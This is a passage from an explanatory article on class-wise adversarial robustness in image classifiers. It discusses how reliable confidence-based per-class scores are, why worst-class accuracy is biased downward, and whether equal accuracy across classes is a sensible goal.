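They also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally, but this again depends on the scale. The gap between the strongest and weakest class tends to grow with the overall score, while the Gini coefficient, which is relative to the average, tends to fall. It averages 0.13 for the five networks with the highest overall scores and 0.25 for the eight with the lowest.

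With 1,000 images per class, the method guarantees with 95% confidence that all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values. The gap between two classes can be off by up to 0.137, and three of the 17 networks have gaps smaller than that. By the same formula, 50 images in each of 1,000 ImageNet classes give a margin of 0.41, on a scale with a maximum of 1.25. These margins are conservative, so the actual errors are probably much smaller, but the ImageNet profiles need more images before anyone relies on the score of a single class.

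Confidence is also an imperfect guide to robustness. The raw scores only roughly matched the ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Shah and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.87 by rescaling the networks' confidence until the scores best matched the ranking by ordinary accuracy. The method is most useful for finding classes worth testing with a proper attack.

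### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Many of these studies judge a repair by the accuracy of the lowest-scoring class. That figure is too low on average, because the lowest-scoring class is usually one whose test images happened to be hard for the network. For example, if a network's true accuracy were exactly 50% in every class, the lowest measured accuracy would usually be below 50%.

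| Test set | Classes | Images per class | Lowest class accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | between 37% and 38% |
| ImageNet validation | 1,000 | 50 | 27% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | 10 | 4% |

On CIFAR-100, a class could score 12 points below average by chance, even if the network's true accuracy is the same for every class. That class would probably score higher on new images without any repair, so a repair could appear to fix it.

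When accuracies are very low, the worst-class figure also depends on a handful of correct answers. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) lists a worst-class robust accuracy of 2% for CFA on CIFAR-100, which is two images out of 100. The 95% interval for that class runs from 0.2% to 7%, even before allowing for its selection as the lowest of 100 classes. For this reason, Zhao et al. and Li et al. use the average of the weakest tenth of classes. That average is steadier but still biased downward, and in the example with equal classes it would be near 41%.

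Averaging over training runs does not remove the bias, because the chance effects of which images were sampled remain. *DAFA* averages its results over 15 networks, taken from the last five passes of three runs. This reduces run-to-run noise, although networks from neighbouring passes of the same run are probably much alike.

It is safer to choose the lowest class on one half of the images and report its accuracy on the other half. That figure tends to slightly overestimate the true minimum, because the chosen class may not really be the weakest. The usual figure is too low, so printing both gives a useful range. The report should also state the number of images per class and how low the minimum would fall if all classes had the same true accuracy. For a before-and-after comparison, naming the class in advance is better. "Robust accuracy on cats rose from 17% to 30%" refers to the same 1,000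 photographs throughout, whereas the lowest class may be cat before the repair and deer after it.

### Should every class have the same accuracy?

Xu and colleagues set equal accuracy and equal robustness across classes as the goal. This goal is most justified when someone can exploit the weakest class or when the same people always bear the errors. Benz and colleagues note that an attacker will choose the class that is easiest to fool, so an average is a poor measure of safety if that class is pedestrians. Xu and colleagues mention face recognition that protects some ethnic communities less well than others, and high accuracy for one group does not compensate another.

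The objection to equalizing errors is that some classes are harder, so it may help the hard class less than it harms the easy one. In the example with two spreads, a boundary at −0.67 gives both classes an ordinary error of 9.1%. The hard class's error falls from 12.1%, but the easy class's error nearly doubles from 4.9%, and the average error rises.

Measures of inequality improve when the gap between classes narrows, even if most of the change is lost accuracy in the stronger classes. Benz and colleagues tried a method that raises a class's weight after each training pass if its accuracy is below average and lowers it otherwise. Cats, the weakest class, went from more than 30 points below average in robust accuracy to about 15 below. But their accuracy rose only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes lost about 10 points on average, and their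 decline narrowed the gap more than the improvement in cats did.

Ambiguous labels are another reason for caution. Equal accuracy on a pair such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" would only mean that the network splits its guesses evenly between them. Multi-label scoring or merging the two classes makes more sense than retraining. In the GF-Score results, the same ImageNet class was the weakest in three of five networks and scored zero, to three decimals, in two of them. Shah and colleagues call it viaduct, but its code, n04525038, belongs to velvet, a fabric that can appear on a purse, a dress or a cushion. A network that labels such an image "purse" is not necessarily wrong, and a repair that forced it to predict "velvet" would probably lower its accuracy on purses.

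For most uses, a minimum accuracy for each important class is a better goal than equal accuracy across classes, because equality can be reached by making the other classes worse. The minimum should depend on how serious errors in that class are. For a class that an intervention harmed, the accuracy before the intervention is a natural target because the network has already achieved it. A class that was always difficult needs a different remedy, such as more training images or clearer labels, since undoing the intervention would not help it.
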